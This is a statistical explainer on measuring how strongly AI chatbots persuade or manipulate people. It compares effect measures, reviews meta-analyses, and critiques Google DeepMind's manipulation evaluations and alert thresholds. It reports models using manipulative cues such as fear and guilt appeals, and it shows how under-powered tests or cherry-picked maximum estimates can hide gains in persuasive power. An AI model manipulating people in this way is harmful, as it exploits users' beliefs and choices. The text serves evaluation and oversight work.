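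Correlations between cues and outcomes don't solve this, because the model chooses its tactics in response to the person. Imagine 100 receptive people, 60% of whom would change their minds without an appeal to fear, and 100 resistant people, 10% of whom would. Suppose an appeal to fear raises each person's chance by five percentage points, and the model tries it on 20 of the receptive people and 80 of the resistant ones:

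| | Receptive people who change | Resistant people who change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | 13 of 20 | 12 of 80 | 25 of 100 |
| No appeal to fear | 48 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 50 of 100 |

Overall, people who hear the appeal are half as likely to change their minds as people who don't, even though the appeal makes people in both groups more likely to do so. The negative correlations for fear and guilt in the DeepMind study could have arisen this way.

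Longer conversations cause a similar distortion. They give the model more chances to use a cue, and how long someone keeps talking may depend on whether the arguments are working. The researchers also did not correct for the number of correlations they tested. Eight cues and four outcomes would make 32 correlations, and one or two of those would look significant even if no cue were related to any outcome. They left out the rarest cues, so they tested somewhat fewer than 32.

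To measure the effect of an appeal to fear, researchers would have to assign the appeal itself. They could have the model write two versions of each reply that differ only in whether they include the appeal, then randomly choose which one the participant sees.

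## Comparing results from different studies

When two results have different baselines, the measures can disagree about which effect is larger. Akbulut and colleagues published counts for every outcome in their experiments, so each measure can be worked out for each result:

| Outcome | With cards | With the AI | Difference | Relative risk | Odds ratio | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
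| Finance, explicit steering: strengthened their view | 99 of 588 (16.8%) | 316 of 644 (49.1%) | 32.2 points | 2.91 | 4.76 | 39% |
| Finance, explicit steering: flipped | 153 of 435 (35.2%) | 327 of 502 (65.1%) | 30.0 points | 1.85 | 3.44 | 46% |
| Policy, non-explicit steering: signed a petition | 409 of 1,218 (33.6%) | 462 of 1,192 (38.8%) | 5.2 points | 1.15 | 1.25 | 8% |
| Policy, non-explicit steering: donated | 147 of 1,218 (12.1%) | 174 of 1,192 (14.6%) | 2.5 points | 1.21 | 1.25 | 3% |

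In finance, the AI had a larger effect on strengthened views than on flips by every measure except the persuasion rate. It strengthened the views of slightly more people per hundred than it flipped. The persuasion rate is lower for strengthened views because it measures the effect as a share of the people the AI could have moved. Among card readers, 83 in 100 had not strengthened their view, compared with 65 in 100 who had not flipped.

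In the policy domain, the odds ratio is the same for petitions and donations. The percentage-point difference is twice as large for petitions as for donations, while the relative risk is slightly larger for donations.

Whether the two finance effects differ by more than chance also depends on the measure. The two results are independent because they come from different people, grouped by which fund they favoured at the start. The gap between the results is well within the margin of error for the percentage-point difference, and within it for the odds ratio and the persuasion rate. For the relative risk, the gap is far too large to be chance. A researcher could truthfully report either that the AI had a significantly larger effect on strengthened views or that there was no significant difference.

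### When each measure stays constant

A measure gives the same answer at every baseline only if the AI influences people in a particular way:

- **The percentage-point difference** is constant if every population contains the same share of people whom the AI can move. Suppose 30 people in 100 are waverers who choose the fund only after talking to the AI. The other 70 have made up their minds, and populations differ only in how many of them favour the fund.
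- **The relative risk** is constant if the AI multiplies everyone's chance of making the choice by the same number. Suppose only supporters of a policy ever sign a petition for it, and the AI raises the share of supporters who sign from 40% to 50%. The relative risk is then 1.25 whether supporters make up a fifth of the population or most of it.
- **The persuasion rate** is constant if each person who would not otherwise make the choice has the same chance of being moved, and the AI pushes nobody away.
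- **The odds ratio** is constant if the AI shifts everyone's leaning by the same distance on a hidden scale, and people make the choice once their leaning passes some threshold. The leanings must follow a particular bell-shaped curve, called the logistic distribution. The AI then changes the most choices where many people are close to the threshold.

These are simple sufficient conditions, and other mechanisms could produce the same patterns. But the choice between them matters a great deal for prediction. Here is what the finance flip result would imply for people with a lower or higher baseline than the original 35.2%:

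| What stays constant | Predicted rate with the AI if the baseline is 10% | If the baseline is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of 30.0 points | 40% | 90% |
| Relative risk of 1.85 | 19% | 111% (impossible) |
| Odds ratio of 3.44 | 28% | 84% |
| Persuasion rate of 46% | 52% | 78% |

At a baseline of 10%, the predictions range from 19% to 52%. The finance experiment can't show which prediction is right, because all four measures are calculated from the same two rates and therefore fit them perfectly. To choose between them, researchers need results at several baselines or a good reason to believe in one of the mechanisms.

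### Separating the effect from the baseline

Colnet and colleagues investigated which measures can separate a treatment's effect from the baseline. They first show that, with any of the usual measures, researchers can always describe the outcome within each subgroup as a baseline combined with an effect on that measure's scale. For the percentage-point difference, the effect is an amount added to the baseline rate. For the relative risk, it is a multiplier of the rate, and for the odds ratio, a multiplier of the odds.

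The measures behave differently when researchers combine subgroups. Suppose an AI doubles the share of new investors who choose a fund but has no effect on experienced investors, and there are equal numbers of each:

| | Both groups have a baseline of 20% | New investors 10%, experienced 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rate without the AI | 20% | 25% |
| Overall rate with the AI | 30% | 30% |
| Overall relative risk | 1.5 | 1.2 |

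In both columns, the relative risk is 2 for new investors and 1 for experienced ones. The overall relative risk still falls from 1.5 to 1.2, because new investors make up a smaller share of the people who would choose the fund without the AI. If the AI instead raised the share choosing the fund by 20 percentage points among new investors and had no effect on experienced ones, the overall difference would be 10 points with either set of baselines.

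Colnet and colleagues prove that, among collapsible measures, only the percentage-point difference (or a rescaled version of it) has this property for every pattern of subgroup effects. For yes-or-no choices, the result applies only when the baseline rate plus the effect stays between 0% and 100%.

This is a theorem about how effects combine, so it doesn't show that an AI will add the same number of percentage points in another population. Colnet and colleagues give a counterexample, borrowed from the epidemiologist Anders Huitfeldt. In an imaginary trial, researchers force a random group of people to play Russian roulette once, then count deaths from any cause over 28 days. In any population, the gun kills one in six of the people who would otherwise have survived. This raises the death rate by 16.5 percentage points if 1% would have died anyway, but by only 6.7 points if 60% would have.

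The ratio of the two survival rates is 5/6 in both populations. Subtracting this ratio from 1 gives 1/6, the persuasion rate with death as the "target choice".

If a treatment pushes people in only one direction, Colnet and colleagues recommend comparing its effect with the number of people it could have affected. They trace this advice to a 1958 article by the statistician Mindel Sheps. If an AI promotes a choice, it can affect only the people who would not otherwise make that choice, which leads to the persuasion rate. If it talks people out of a choice, it can affect only those who would otherwise make it, which leads to the relative risk.

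Even without backfire, an overall persuasion rate can change with the baselines if some subgroups are easier to persuade than others. It is constant across populations only if the rate is the same for everyone, or if people's persuadability is unrelated to their baseline.

### The case for the odds ratio

Some epidemiologists think the odds ratio is the best measure for comparing studies. Suhail Doi and colleagues argued in 2020 that it is "portable", meaning it doesn't systematically vary with the baseline, and that medical researchers should use it instead of the relative risk.

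The baseline limits how large a relative risk can be. At a baseline of 60%, the relative risk can't exceed 1.67, because 1.67 times 60% is 100%. At a baseline of 10%, it can reach 10. Two studies may therefore have different relative risks partly because their baselines allow different maximums. The baseline also limits the percentage-point difference, but an odds ratio can take any positive value at any baseline between 0% and 100%.

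This shows that the odds ratio could stay constant, not that it does. The persuasion rate has the same advantage for positive effects, because it can take any value up to 100% whatever the baseline.

Xiao and colleagues replied to Doi's group with evidence from tens of thousands of medical meta-analyses, in which trials with lower baselines tended to have higher odds ratios. Chance could produce part of that pattern, because a comparison group with unusually few cases makes the baseline look low and the odds ratio look high. But the finding still undermines the general assumption that odds ratios stay the same across different baselines. There is no comparable body of evidence for AI persuasion.

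Non-collapsibility is a further difficulty, because the overall odds ratio also depends on how much people's baselines vary within each population.

### Three tasks, four measures

The flip results from the DeepMind experiments offer a small test of whether any measure stays constant between tasks. These are the results for explicit steering:

| Task | Baseline | With the AI | Difference | Relative risk | Odds ratio | Persuasion rate |
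|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 31.5% | about 49% | 18 points | 1.56 | 2.10 | 26% |
| Finance | 35.2% | 65.1% | 30 points | 1.85 | 3.44 | 46% |
| Health | 46.3% | 55.1% | 9 points | 1.19 | 1.42 | 16% |

None of the measures is close to constant. All four put finance first, policy second and health last.

The comparison between policy and finance is especially useful because their baselines are so similar that the difference between them could be due to chance. Predicting the finance result from the policy result gives nearly the same figure whichever measure is held constant: 53% for the percentage-point change, 55% for the relative risk, 53% for the odds ratio and 52% for the persuasion rate. The actual figure was 65.1%, so no change of scale can explain why the AI did better in finance.

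For health, the policy result predicts that between 60% and 72% would flip, depending on the measure. Only 55.1% did.

The tasks had different participants, decisions, cards and conversations. The stronger health cards and the model's safety training on medical topics may both have contributed to the difference in results. A better measure can remove a difference that comes only from the baseline, but the tasks would still differ because one involves choosing between supplements and the other between funds.

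### Persuasion rates from very different studies

In a 2010 review, the economists DellaVigna and Gentzkow tried to put very different kinds of persuasion on one scale, listing persuasion rates for sources ranging from clothing catalogues to television. Their rates for catalogues, canvassing, phone calls and newspapers mostly fall between 4% and 20%, so the 46% in the finance task looks very high by comparison.

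The catalogue study counted real purchases and the canvassing studies counted votes, while the finance participants moved imaginary money a few minutes after talking to the AI. The comparison groups also differed: customers who received 12 catalogues instead of 17, households that received no newspaper subscription, and finance participants who read persuasive cards. The persuasion rate accounts for how many people were left to persuade in each study, but not for how hard it was to persuade them.

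The review is still a good precedent because it reported the underlying rates and the difference in exposure alongside each persuasion rate, so Jun and Lee could recalculate the figures years later.

### Standardised differences

A meta-analysis combines estimates from several studies. Studies of persuasion use many different scales, so researchers often convert each result to a standardised mean difference:

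standardised difference = (average with the AI − average in the comparison group) / standard deviation

Hedges' g, a common version of the standardised difference, includes a small correction for studies with few participants.

Dividing a shift in people's answers by the standard deviation puts results from a five-point scale and a 100-point scale into the same units, but it also makes the result depend on who took part. A 10-point shift is 0.5 standard deviations if the standard deviation of people's answers is 20, but 0.25 if it is 40. If a study recruits only people who already hold a belief strongly, their answers will vary less, and the same shift will look larger.

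Researchers can also choose different standard deviations within one study. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 30 both before and after a conversation, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two. The changes in people's ratings then have a standard deviation of about 13.4. A three-point effect is 0.10 standard deviations of the ratings, or 0.22 standard deviations of the changes.

Yes-or-no choices need a further conversion. One common method multiplies the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by 0.55, which assumes that a hidden continuous scale lies behind the choice. Another codes the choice as 0 or 1 and divides the difference in rates by the standard deviation of the choice. For the finance flips, the two methods give 0.68 and 0.63. But if a chatbot raised the share of people who send money to a fraudster from 0.1% to 0.3%, the first method would give 0.61, which counts as a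 fairly large effect, and the second would give 0.04, which counts as negligible.

### Meta-analyses of AI persuasion

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. Each study compared a language model with human persuaders or human-written messages. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

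The comparison group had also received a persuasive message, so a difference of zero means that the AI and the humans were equally persuasive. Both could have had a large effect or almost none.

The results also differ widely between studies. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that 76% of the variation between results (I²) reflects real differences rather than sampling error. Based on the published figures, and if the 12 estimates are about equally precise, the true result of another such study could easily be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.3. The interval from −0.05 to 0.09 is narrower because it covers only the uncertainty in the average.

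An earlier version, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, included eight studies and found an average of 0.01, with an I² of 65%. Both versions found an average near zero and substantial variation between studies.

Some of the variation probably comes from combining different outcomes. Only one of the 12 estimates in the later version measured a choice (the quiz answers in the experiment with Claude and paid human persuaders). Most of the rest measured attitudes or support for a policy, one measured intentions, and two measured only how effective people thought a message was.

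Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation using the type of model, the topic and whether people had a conversation or read a single message. None of these made a significant difference on its own. Together, the three factors appeared to explain 82% of the variation, but that analysis estimated six numbers from only 12 results. GPT-3 models looked slightly less persuasive than GPT-4 models when the researchers tested model type alone, but significantly more persuasive in the combined analysis. The researchers warn that the combined analysis may be overfitted, meaning that it may fit noise rather than a real pattern.

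The results are also old by the standards of AI. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results therefore don't include the 2026 experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 raised more money than professional canvassers.

A broader meta-analysis by Huang and Wang covered 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. According to a summary in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, AI and human communicators had similar effects on perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, but AI was less effective at changing what people intended to do. AI influenced behaviour more than human communicators did in one-way communication, such as newscasts, but not in two-way communication, such as live chats. By contrast, in the combined analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, AI did better in conversations than in single messages. The two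 reviews covered different kinds of AI and outcomes, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between the AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour, which is a reason not to combine the two kinds of result. In its second study, how much people said they had learned strongly predicted attitude change (a correlation of 0.85) but not behaviour (−0.16). Giving people information about the issue was one of the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for changing behaviour.

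The reported statistics suggest that each correlation between learning and behaviour was calculated from only about eight data points, so a moderate relationship could have gone undetected. Still, if a meta-analysis averaged the learning and behaviour outcomes, its ranking of strategies could be wrong for both.

Averaging results may be misleading even when they measure the same outcome. Averaging the results from Velez and colleagues for covert and open chatbot use (0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations) would give about 0.2, which is not close to either effect. A meta-analysis is more informative if it groups studies by outcome, comparison group and type of exposure before averaging them.

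### Reweighting results for another population

Differences in who took part are easier to correct. If an AI affects some kinds of people more than others, researchers can recalculate its overall effect for a population with a different mix of people.

Take the earlier example in which an AI raised the share choosing a fund from 20% to 60% among new investors and from 55% to 70% among experienced ones. New investors made up 60% of the study. Suppose a regulator wants to know the likely effect on a bank's customers, only 20% of whom are new investors:

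1. Calculate the rate without the AI: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 55% = 48%.
2. Calculate the rate with the AI: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 70% = 68%.
3. Calculate whichever measures are needed from those two rates.

| | Study participants | Bank's customers |
|---|---|---|
| Rate without the AI | 34% | 48% |
| Rate with the AI | 64% | 68% |
| Difference | 30 points | 20 points |
| Relative risk | 1.88 | 1.42 |
| Odds ratio | 3.45 | 2.30 |
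| Persuasion rate | 45% | 38% |

This method works for every measure, but it assumes that the bank's new and experienced investors would each behave like their counterparts in the study, both with and without the AI.

Colnet and colleagues also describe a method that carries over each subgroup's effect instead of its two rates. For the percentage-point difference, the calculation is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 15 = 20 points. The bank's customers can have different baselines from the study participants, as long as the AI adds the same number of points in each subgroup as it did in the study.

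The method also works for other collapsible measures, with different weights. For the persuasion rate, each group's weight is the number of people in it who would not otherwise choose the fund. In every 100 customers, that is 16 new investors and 36 experienced ones. The AI persuades half of the 16 and a third of the 36, or 20 of the 52, which is 38% again.

The choice of measure matters if the baselines differ. Suppose the bank has already advertised the fund, so that 70% of its experienced investors would choose it anyway, instead of 55%. New investors still have a baseline of 20%. The predicted effect on all customers is then:

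| What stays constant in each subgroup | Predicted overall difference |
|---|---|
| Persuasion rate | 16 points |
| Odds ratio | 17 points |
| Percentage-point difference | 20 points |
| Relative risk | 23 points |

The original study can't show which prediction is best. Without good evidence about how the AI influences people, an evaluator should report the range of predictions.

Colnet and colleagues show that predicting the percentage-point difference in a target population can require less information than predicting the other measures. In one of their simulations, six characteristics affected the outcome, and four of them differed between the study and the target population. Only two of those four changed the treatment's effect in points, so adjusting for those two was enough to predict the difference correctly. Predicting the other measures required adjusting for all four. This advantage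 disappears if the effect in points depends on the baseline, as it does in Russian roulette, because anything that changes the baseline then changes the effect too.

Reweighting also makes estimates less precise when it relies heavily on a small subgroup. If the investor study had 1,000 participants, split evenly between the AI and the comparison group, the margin of error would be about 6 points for the study's own population and 8 for the bank's customers. If the study had no experienced investors, reweighting could not show how the AI would affect them.

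Researchers can adjust only for characteristics they have measured. Reweighting can't correct for a different comparison group, a different task or a different length of conversation.

### What a study should publish

Hölbling and colleagues had to exclude four studies because they lacked the necessary statistics, and writing to the authors did not produce enough information. A few tables of counts would prevent this. For each randomly assigned group, a study should publish:

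| What to publish | What others can calculate |
|---|---|
| How many people the researchers assigned, and how many gave a final answer | The possible bias from dropout |
| How many made the target choice, made the opposite choice or did neither | The baseline and raw success rates, the difference, the relative risk, the odds ratio, and the formula values and bounds for both persuasion rates |
| The same choices, split by whether people used the AI | The complier effect and the persuasion rate among compliers |
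| The same choices, split by people's starting positions | Results for people who began opposed, neutral or in favour |
| All of these counts for each important subgroup | Reweighted results and checks for backfire |
| For ratings, the average and standard deviation before and after, and the correlation between them | Standardised differences for final ratings and for changes |

The bank's chatbot offer from the previous section shows how far a few counts can go. Suppose the bank made the offer to 1,000 customers and withheld it from another 1,000, and everyone gave a final answer:

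| | Chose the fund | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Offered the chatbot and used it | 120 | 480 |
| Offered the chatbot but ignored it | 240 | 160 |
| Not offered the chatbot | 300 | 700 |

A reader can use these six counts to calculate the relative risk (1.20), the odds ratio (1.31) and the effect of assignment. Under the assumptions described earlier, they can also calculate the complier effect and the persuasion rate among compliers. None of these measures alone is enough to recover the six counts.

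If each person makes several decisions, the study should also report the number of people, the number of decisions, and how the decisions were grouped by person. Ten quiz answers from one participant contain less information than one answer each from ten participants, so treating one person's answers as independent can make the margin of error too small.

Readers need to know what a study's counts mean, so the study should state its cut-off for a changed belief, say whether it counted signatures on an opposing petition, and publish the material that the comparison group saw.

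Akbulut and colleagues meet much of this standard. They report counts for each outcome and provide the full text of many of their materials. But they don't give separate counts for the AI groups and the card readers within each country, which are needed to reweight the results for a different mix of countries. They say they aim to release their data publicly, which would let others do this.

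## Comparing models within one evaluation

Comparing models is easier than comparing studies when researchers test the models side by side. If they randomly assign people to one of several models or a comparison group during the same period, and give everyone the same task, all the models share one baseline rate. The percentage-point difference, the relative risk, the odds ratio and both persuasion rates then all rise with p1, so they put the models in the same order, as does the raw success rate.

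The measures still disagree about how far apart the models are. Here are two imaginary models with a shared baseline of 20%:

| Measure | Model A | Model B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw success rate | 40% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Percentage-point difference | 20 points | 40 points | 2.0 |
| Relative risk | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Odds ratio | 2.67 | 6.00 | 2.25 |
| Persuasion rate (forward) | 25% | 50% | 2.0 |
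| Backward persuasion rate | 50% | 67% | 1.3 |

Depending on the measure, a headline writer could describe model B as 33% or 125% more persuasive than model A. It is clearer to say that 20 more people in every 100 make the target choice with model B than with model A. That figure doesn't depend on the comparison group, because the 20% baseline cancels out: (60 − 20) − (40 − 20) = 60 − 40. Researchers still need the comparison group to find out whether the models influenced people at all.

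The same logic applies to tests without human participants. xAI reported win rates of 8% and 13% for two Grok models in a codeword game. These rates are enough to rank the models without a baseline, as long as both played the same opponent under the same rules.

Evaluators sometimes compare models by checking whether each one's effect relative to the comparison group is statistically significant, which can be misleading. Suppose each group has 200 people, the baseline rate is 35%, and the rates with two models are 44% and 46%. The first model's 9-point effect is not statistically significant, but the second model's 11-point effect is. This does not show that only the second model can persuade people, because the difference between the models is 2 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points.

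### How the comparison can go wrong

Companies release models months apart, so evaluators may be tempted to save money by reusing an old comparison group. Suppose researchers test an old model in spring and a new one in autumn, each with its own comparison group:

| | Baseline | With the AI | Difference | Relative risk | Odds ratio | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, spring | 35% | 55% | 20 points | 1.57 | 2.27 | 31% |
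| New model, autumn | 45% | 64% | 19 points | 1.42 | 2.17 | 35% |

If the researchers had reused the spring comparison group, they would have credited the new model with 29 points instead of 19. The baseline might have risen because of news about the topic, or because the recruitment website attracted different people. Some autumn recruits might also have taken part in the spring.

Running a new comparison group removes that error, but the ranking then depends on the measure. The old model is ahead on three measures and the new model is ahead on the persuasion rate. A better solution is to test the old model again in autumn, alongside the new one, which also takes fewer participants. Comparing two effects that each have their own baseline involves chance errors from four groups instead of two, so it takes about four times as many participants to reach the same precision.

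Models can also receive different amounts of help. In its cybersecurity tests, Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro more tools and longer step limits than earlier models, and acknowledges that this rules out a strict like-for-like comparison. A manipulation test would have the same problem if researchers refined a set of instructions on one model and then reused it unchanged on another.

Refusals can change the ranking even when everything else is equal. Kowal and colleagues found that models differ in how often they attempt persuasion on harmful topics. For example, two models could be tested on a task with a baseline of 35%. The first never refuses, and 50% of people make the target choice after talking to it. The second refuses to promote the target in 40% of conversations, effectively at random, and people in those conversations choose as they would have without it. When it cooperates, 60%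 make the target choice, so its overall rate is 0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 60% = 50%, the same as the first model's.

Assignment to either model has an effect of 15 points, but the second model has an effect of 25 points when it cooperates. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a critical capability level as one at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". The 25-point figure is more relevant to that definition because it comes closer to the model's effect without safeguards.

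Unequal dropout can also make two equally persuasive models appear to differ. If each persuades 50 of 100 people, but one annoys ten of the people it didn't persuade into quitting before the final question, its success rate among those who remain will be 56%, compared with 50% for the other model.

### Gemini 3 Pro against Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind (2026) says it also bases tests of its own models on the evaluations in the 2026 experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. One such test, the smaller British experiment in the Gemini 3 Pro safety report of November 2025, compared flashcards with chatbots that tried to persuade people. The chatbots had a list of optional manipulative tactics, and the researchers measured changes in people's views and their willingness to donate to a cause or sign a petition.

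Google DeepMind found that both Gemini 2.5 Pro and versions of Gemini 3 Pro had a significantly larger effect than the flashcards on most measures. It found no significant difference between the two generations. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when researchers told it to persuade people and when they told it only to help a simulated user decide. The company saw no evidence that the extra cues made it more effective.

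How reassuring this is depends on how many people talked to each model, which is unclear. The report gives the group sizes as 421 for the AI and 189 for the flashcards "for each model". But these add up to 610, the total number of participants, so two models can't each have had their own 421 people. The simplest explanation is that the researchers split participants into three roughly equal groups, with 189 reading flashcards and about 210 talking to each model. However, they also tested several versions of Gemini 3 Pro during development, so the 421 may cover more than two models. It is also possible that each model had a separate experiment with 610 people.

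For any of these designs, researchers can estimate the smallest difference between models that the study could reliably detect. They usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the difference is real. This requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors. Reaching significance takes 1.96 of these, and the other 0.84 allow for the chance that the study underestimates the difference.

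With about 210 people per model and success rates near 50%, the calculation is:

standard error = √[0.5 × 0.5 × (1/210 + 1/211)] = 0.049

smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × 0.049 = 0.14, or 14 percentage points

Flips can only happen among people who began opposed. If those were half of the participants, the smallest detectable difference in flips would be larger:

| What the 421 people cover | People per model | Everyone counts | Only people who began opposed |
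|---|---|---|---|
| Two models that share the flashcard group | about 210 | 14 points | 19 points |
| Three models or versions that share it | about 140 | 17 points | 24 points |
| One model, with a separate experiment for the other | 421 | 17 points | 25 points |

The last design has the most participants but is no better at detecting differences between the models, because people were not randomly assigned between the two experiments. Researchers would have to compare each model with its own flashcard group and then compare the results, which adds the chance errors of both flashcard groups.

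In the later finance experiment, the effect of the explicitly steered model compared with the cards was 30 points. A new model could increase an effect of that size by nearly half, and a study with 210 people per model would still have a one-in-five chance of missing the increase. If the new model changed the choices of 7 more people in every 100, the study would miss the difference about 70% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference, researchers would need about 800 people per model if it was 7 points and nearly 1,600 if it was 5 points.

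Comparing the average change is more sensitive. If ratings varied as in the earlier example (a standard deviation of 30 and a correlation of 0.9 between the first and last answers), this comparison could reliably detect a difference of about 4 scale points with 210 people per model.

### Showing that a model is no worse

A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one. Readers could mistake Google DeepMind's summary, "no significant uplift versus prior models", for evidence that the new model is no more persuasive. Suppose the new model had scored 2 percentage points higher than the old one, with 210 people in each group. The 95% interval would run from about −8 to 12 points, so the new model might sway 8 fewer people in every 100 than the old one, or 12 more.

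Medical researchers face the same problem when they want to show that a cheaper drug works about as well as the standard one. They use a non-inferiority test, in which they first set a margin, the largest shortfall they would accept. The cheaper drug passes only if the data rule out a shortfall bigger than the margin.

For manipulation, the unwanted outcome is an increase in persuasive power. An evaluator could declare in advance that an increase of less than 5 percentage points would be tolerable, and then check whether the upper end of a 90% interval falls below 5. (The interval is 90% because the test looks only at its upper end, which leaves a 5% chance of wrongly passing a model that is exactly at the margin.) These are some possible results when success rates are near 50%:

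| Observed increase | People per model | 90% interval | Significant increase? | Shown to be under 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 210 | −6.0 to 10.0 | no | no |
| 2 points | 2,000 | −0.6 to 4.6 | no | yes |
| 3 points | 5,000 | 1.4 to 4.6 | yes | yes |
| 4 points | 5,000 | 2.4 to 5.6 | yes | no |

In the first row, the study is too small to answer either question. In the third, the new model is definitely more persuasive, but by an amount the evaluator had decided to accept.

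With an ordinary significance test, a company that wants to report "no significant increase" is more likely to succeed if it recruits fewer participants. A non-inferiority test gives it a reason to recruit more. If two models are equally persuasive, a study needs about 1,200 people per model for an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point increase. With 210 people per model, the smallest increase it would have the same chance of ruling out is about 12 points.

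An equivalence test adds a lower limit, so it must also rule out a large decrease. This is the right test for a claim that two models are "the same", but a safety evaluator who is worried only about increases doesn't need it.

Non-inferiority tests against the previous model can also miss small increases that accumulate over several releases. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of its safety and technical summaries, lists Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash with dates between May and September 2026. In a series released that quickly, each model could be 3 points more persuasive than the last and pass a test with a 5-point margin, but the fourth would be 9 points more persuasive than the first. Evaluators can detect this cumulative increase by also comparing each model with a fixed reference model, which they keep available and retest in every round.

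### Reporting only the largest result

A study with several outcomes produces several odds ratios, and a summary may give only the highest, as the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro does with its figure of 3.6. The highest estimate tends to be too high because an estimate is more likely to rank first when random error has raised it.

Suppose a model has a true odds ratio of 2.5 on each of four measures of belief change. Chance errors push the estimates to 1.9, 2.3, 2.8 and 3.2. They average 2.5 on the logarithmic scale, but a company that publishes the highest estimate will report 3.2. If it repeated that measure with new participants, it should expect a result near 2.5.

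The exaggeration grows with the number of measures and shrinks as the study gets larger. If every true odds ratio is 2.5, the typical maximum is:

| Number of measures | Standard error of 0.25 on the log scale | Four times as many participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 3.6 | 3.0 |

A study with 200 people per group would have a standard error of roughly 0.25. The table assumes that errors on different measures are unrelated, but measures taken from the same people usually share some error, which reduces the exaggeration. The true effects may also differ, in which case part of the maximum's lead is real.

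Maximums are especially poor for comparing models. If researchers measure one model on eight outcomes and an equally persuasive model on four, the first model's maximum will typically be 3.6 and the second's 3.2. Testing many versions of a model and reporting the best raises its maximum in the same way. Identical maximums might also come from different measures, so one model could be better at changing minds about policy and the other about investments.

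For a safety decision, overestimating the largest effect at least errs on the side of caution. But the largest estimate can also be too low, and readers can't judge how likely that is without its uncertainty interval. Evaluators can avoid the problem by naming one main outcome before they begin and reporting the results for all the others too.

### Alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's framework (version 3.1, April 2026) sets an "alert threshold" below each critical capability level to warn the company that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. The threshold can be based on expert judgement as well as test results. When a model reaches it, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response, usually with extra safeguards. If the company judges the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant, it may just update the threshold.

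Reaching a threshold therefore doesn't stop a release. Gemini 3 Pro reached the cybersecurity threshold after solving 11 of 12 hard challenges. Google DeepMind then concluded that the model was below the critical level because it couldn't complete any of 13 harder challenges from start to finish.

Under the framework, a model reaches the critical level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind specifies that "additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, which is a reason to use a non-AI comparison group. The company doesn't say how many changed choices would count as substantial, and it calls the level exploratory. The safety report for Gemini 3 Pro states that the results did not come near the alert thresholds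 but gives no values for them, so outsiders can't tell how far below them a model fell.

Later testing appears to be more extensive. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) devotes about 15 pages to harmful manipulation, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the 15 or so pages assess the model against the critical capability level, and one part covers independent external testing.

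Because the critical level refers to expected harm, a threshold should use a measure that connects to it. The simplest version of that connection is:

expected extra harm = number of people who talk to the model × percentage-point difference × average harm per changed choice

An odds ratio can't go into this formula until someone supplies a baseline. Suppose a company set its threshold at an odds ratio of 4, and a model that just reached it had a million conversations about one of two decisions:

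| | Sending money to a fraudster | Buying an unsuitable fund |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline rate | 0.1% | 30% |
| Rate with the AI | 0.4% | 63% |
| Extra people | 3,000 | 332,000 |
| Loss per person | £10,000 | £50 |
| Total extra loss | £30 million | £17 million |

At the same odds ratio, one case has over a hundred times as many extra victims as the other. A single threshold in percentage points wouldn't work either, because a limit of 10 points would flag the model that sells unsuitable funds but not the one that helps fraudsters, although the fraud does more damage.

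A company could instead decide how much harm it would tolerate and calculate the thresholds from that. If the limit were £10 million per million conversations, the threshold would be 0.1 percentage points for fraud and 20 points for the fund. Evaluators could measure a 20-point effect with a modest experiment. But they would need about 23,000 people in each group to detect an increase in fraud from 0.1% to 0.2%, and they would have to let some of those people be defrauded.

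Evaluators have to use harmless tasks in which the target choice is common. To predict the effect on rarer and more serious decisions, they have to assume that one of the effect measures stays constant.

A threshold also has to allow for sampling error and for progress between tests. The model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro calls the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level a "safety buffer". If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular test won't reach the critical level. Suppose experts set the critical level at an effect of 40 points in some test task, and expected models to gain at most 5 points before the next test. With about 200 people in each group, the margin of error is 10 points. If the estimate were 25 points, the true effect could be 35 and might grow to 40 before the next test, so the alert threshold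 should be no higher than 25. With 1,200 people in each group, the margin would be 4 points and the threshold could rise to 31.
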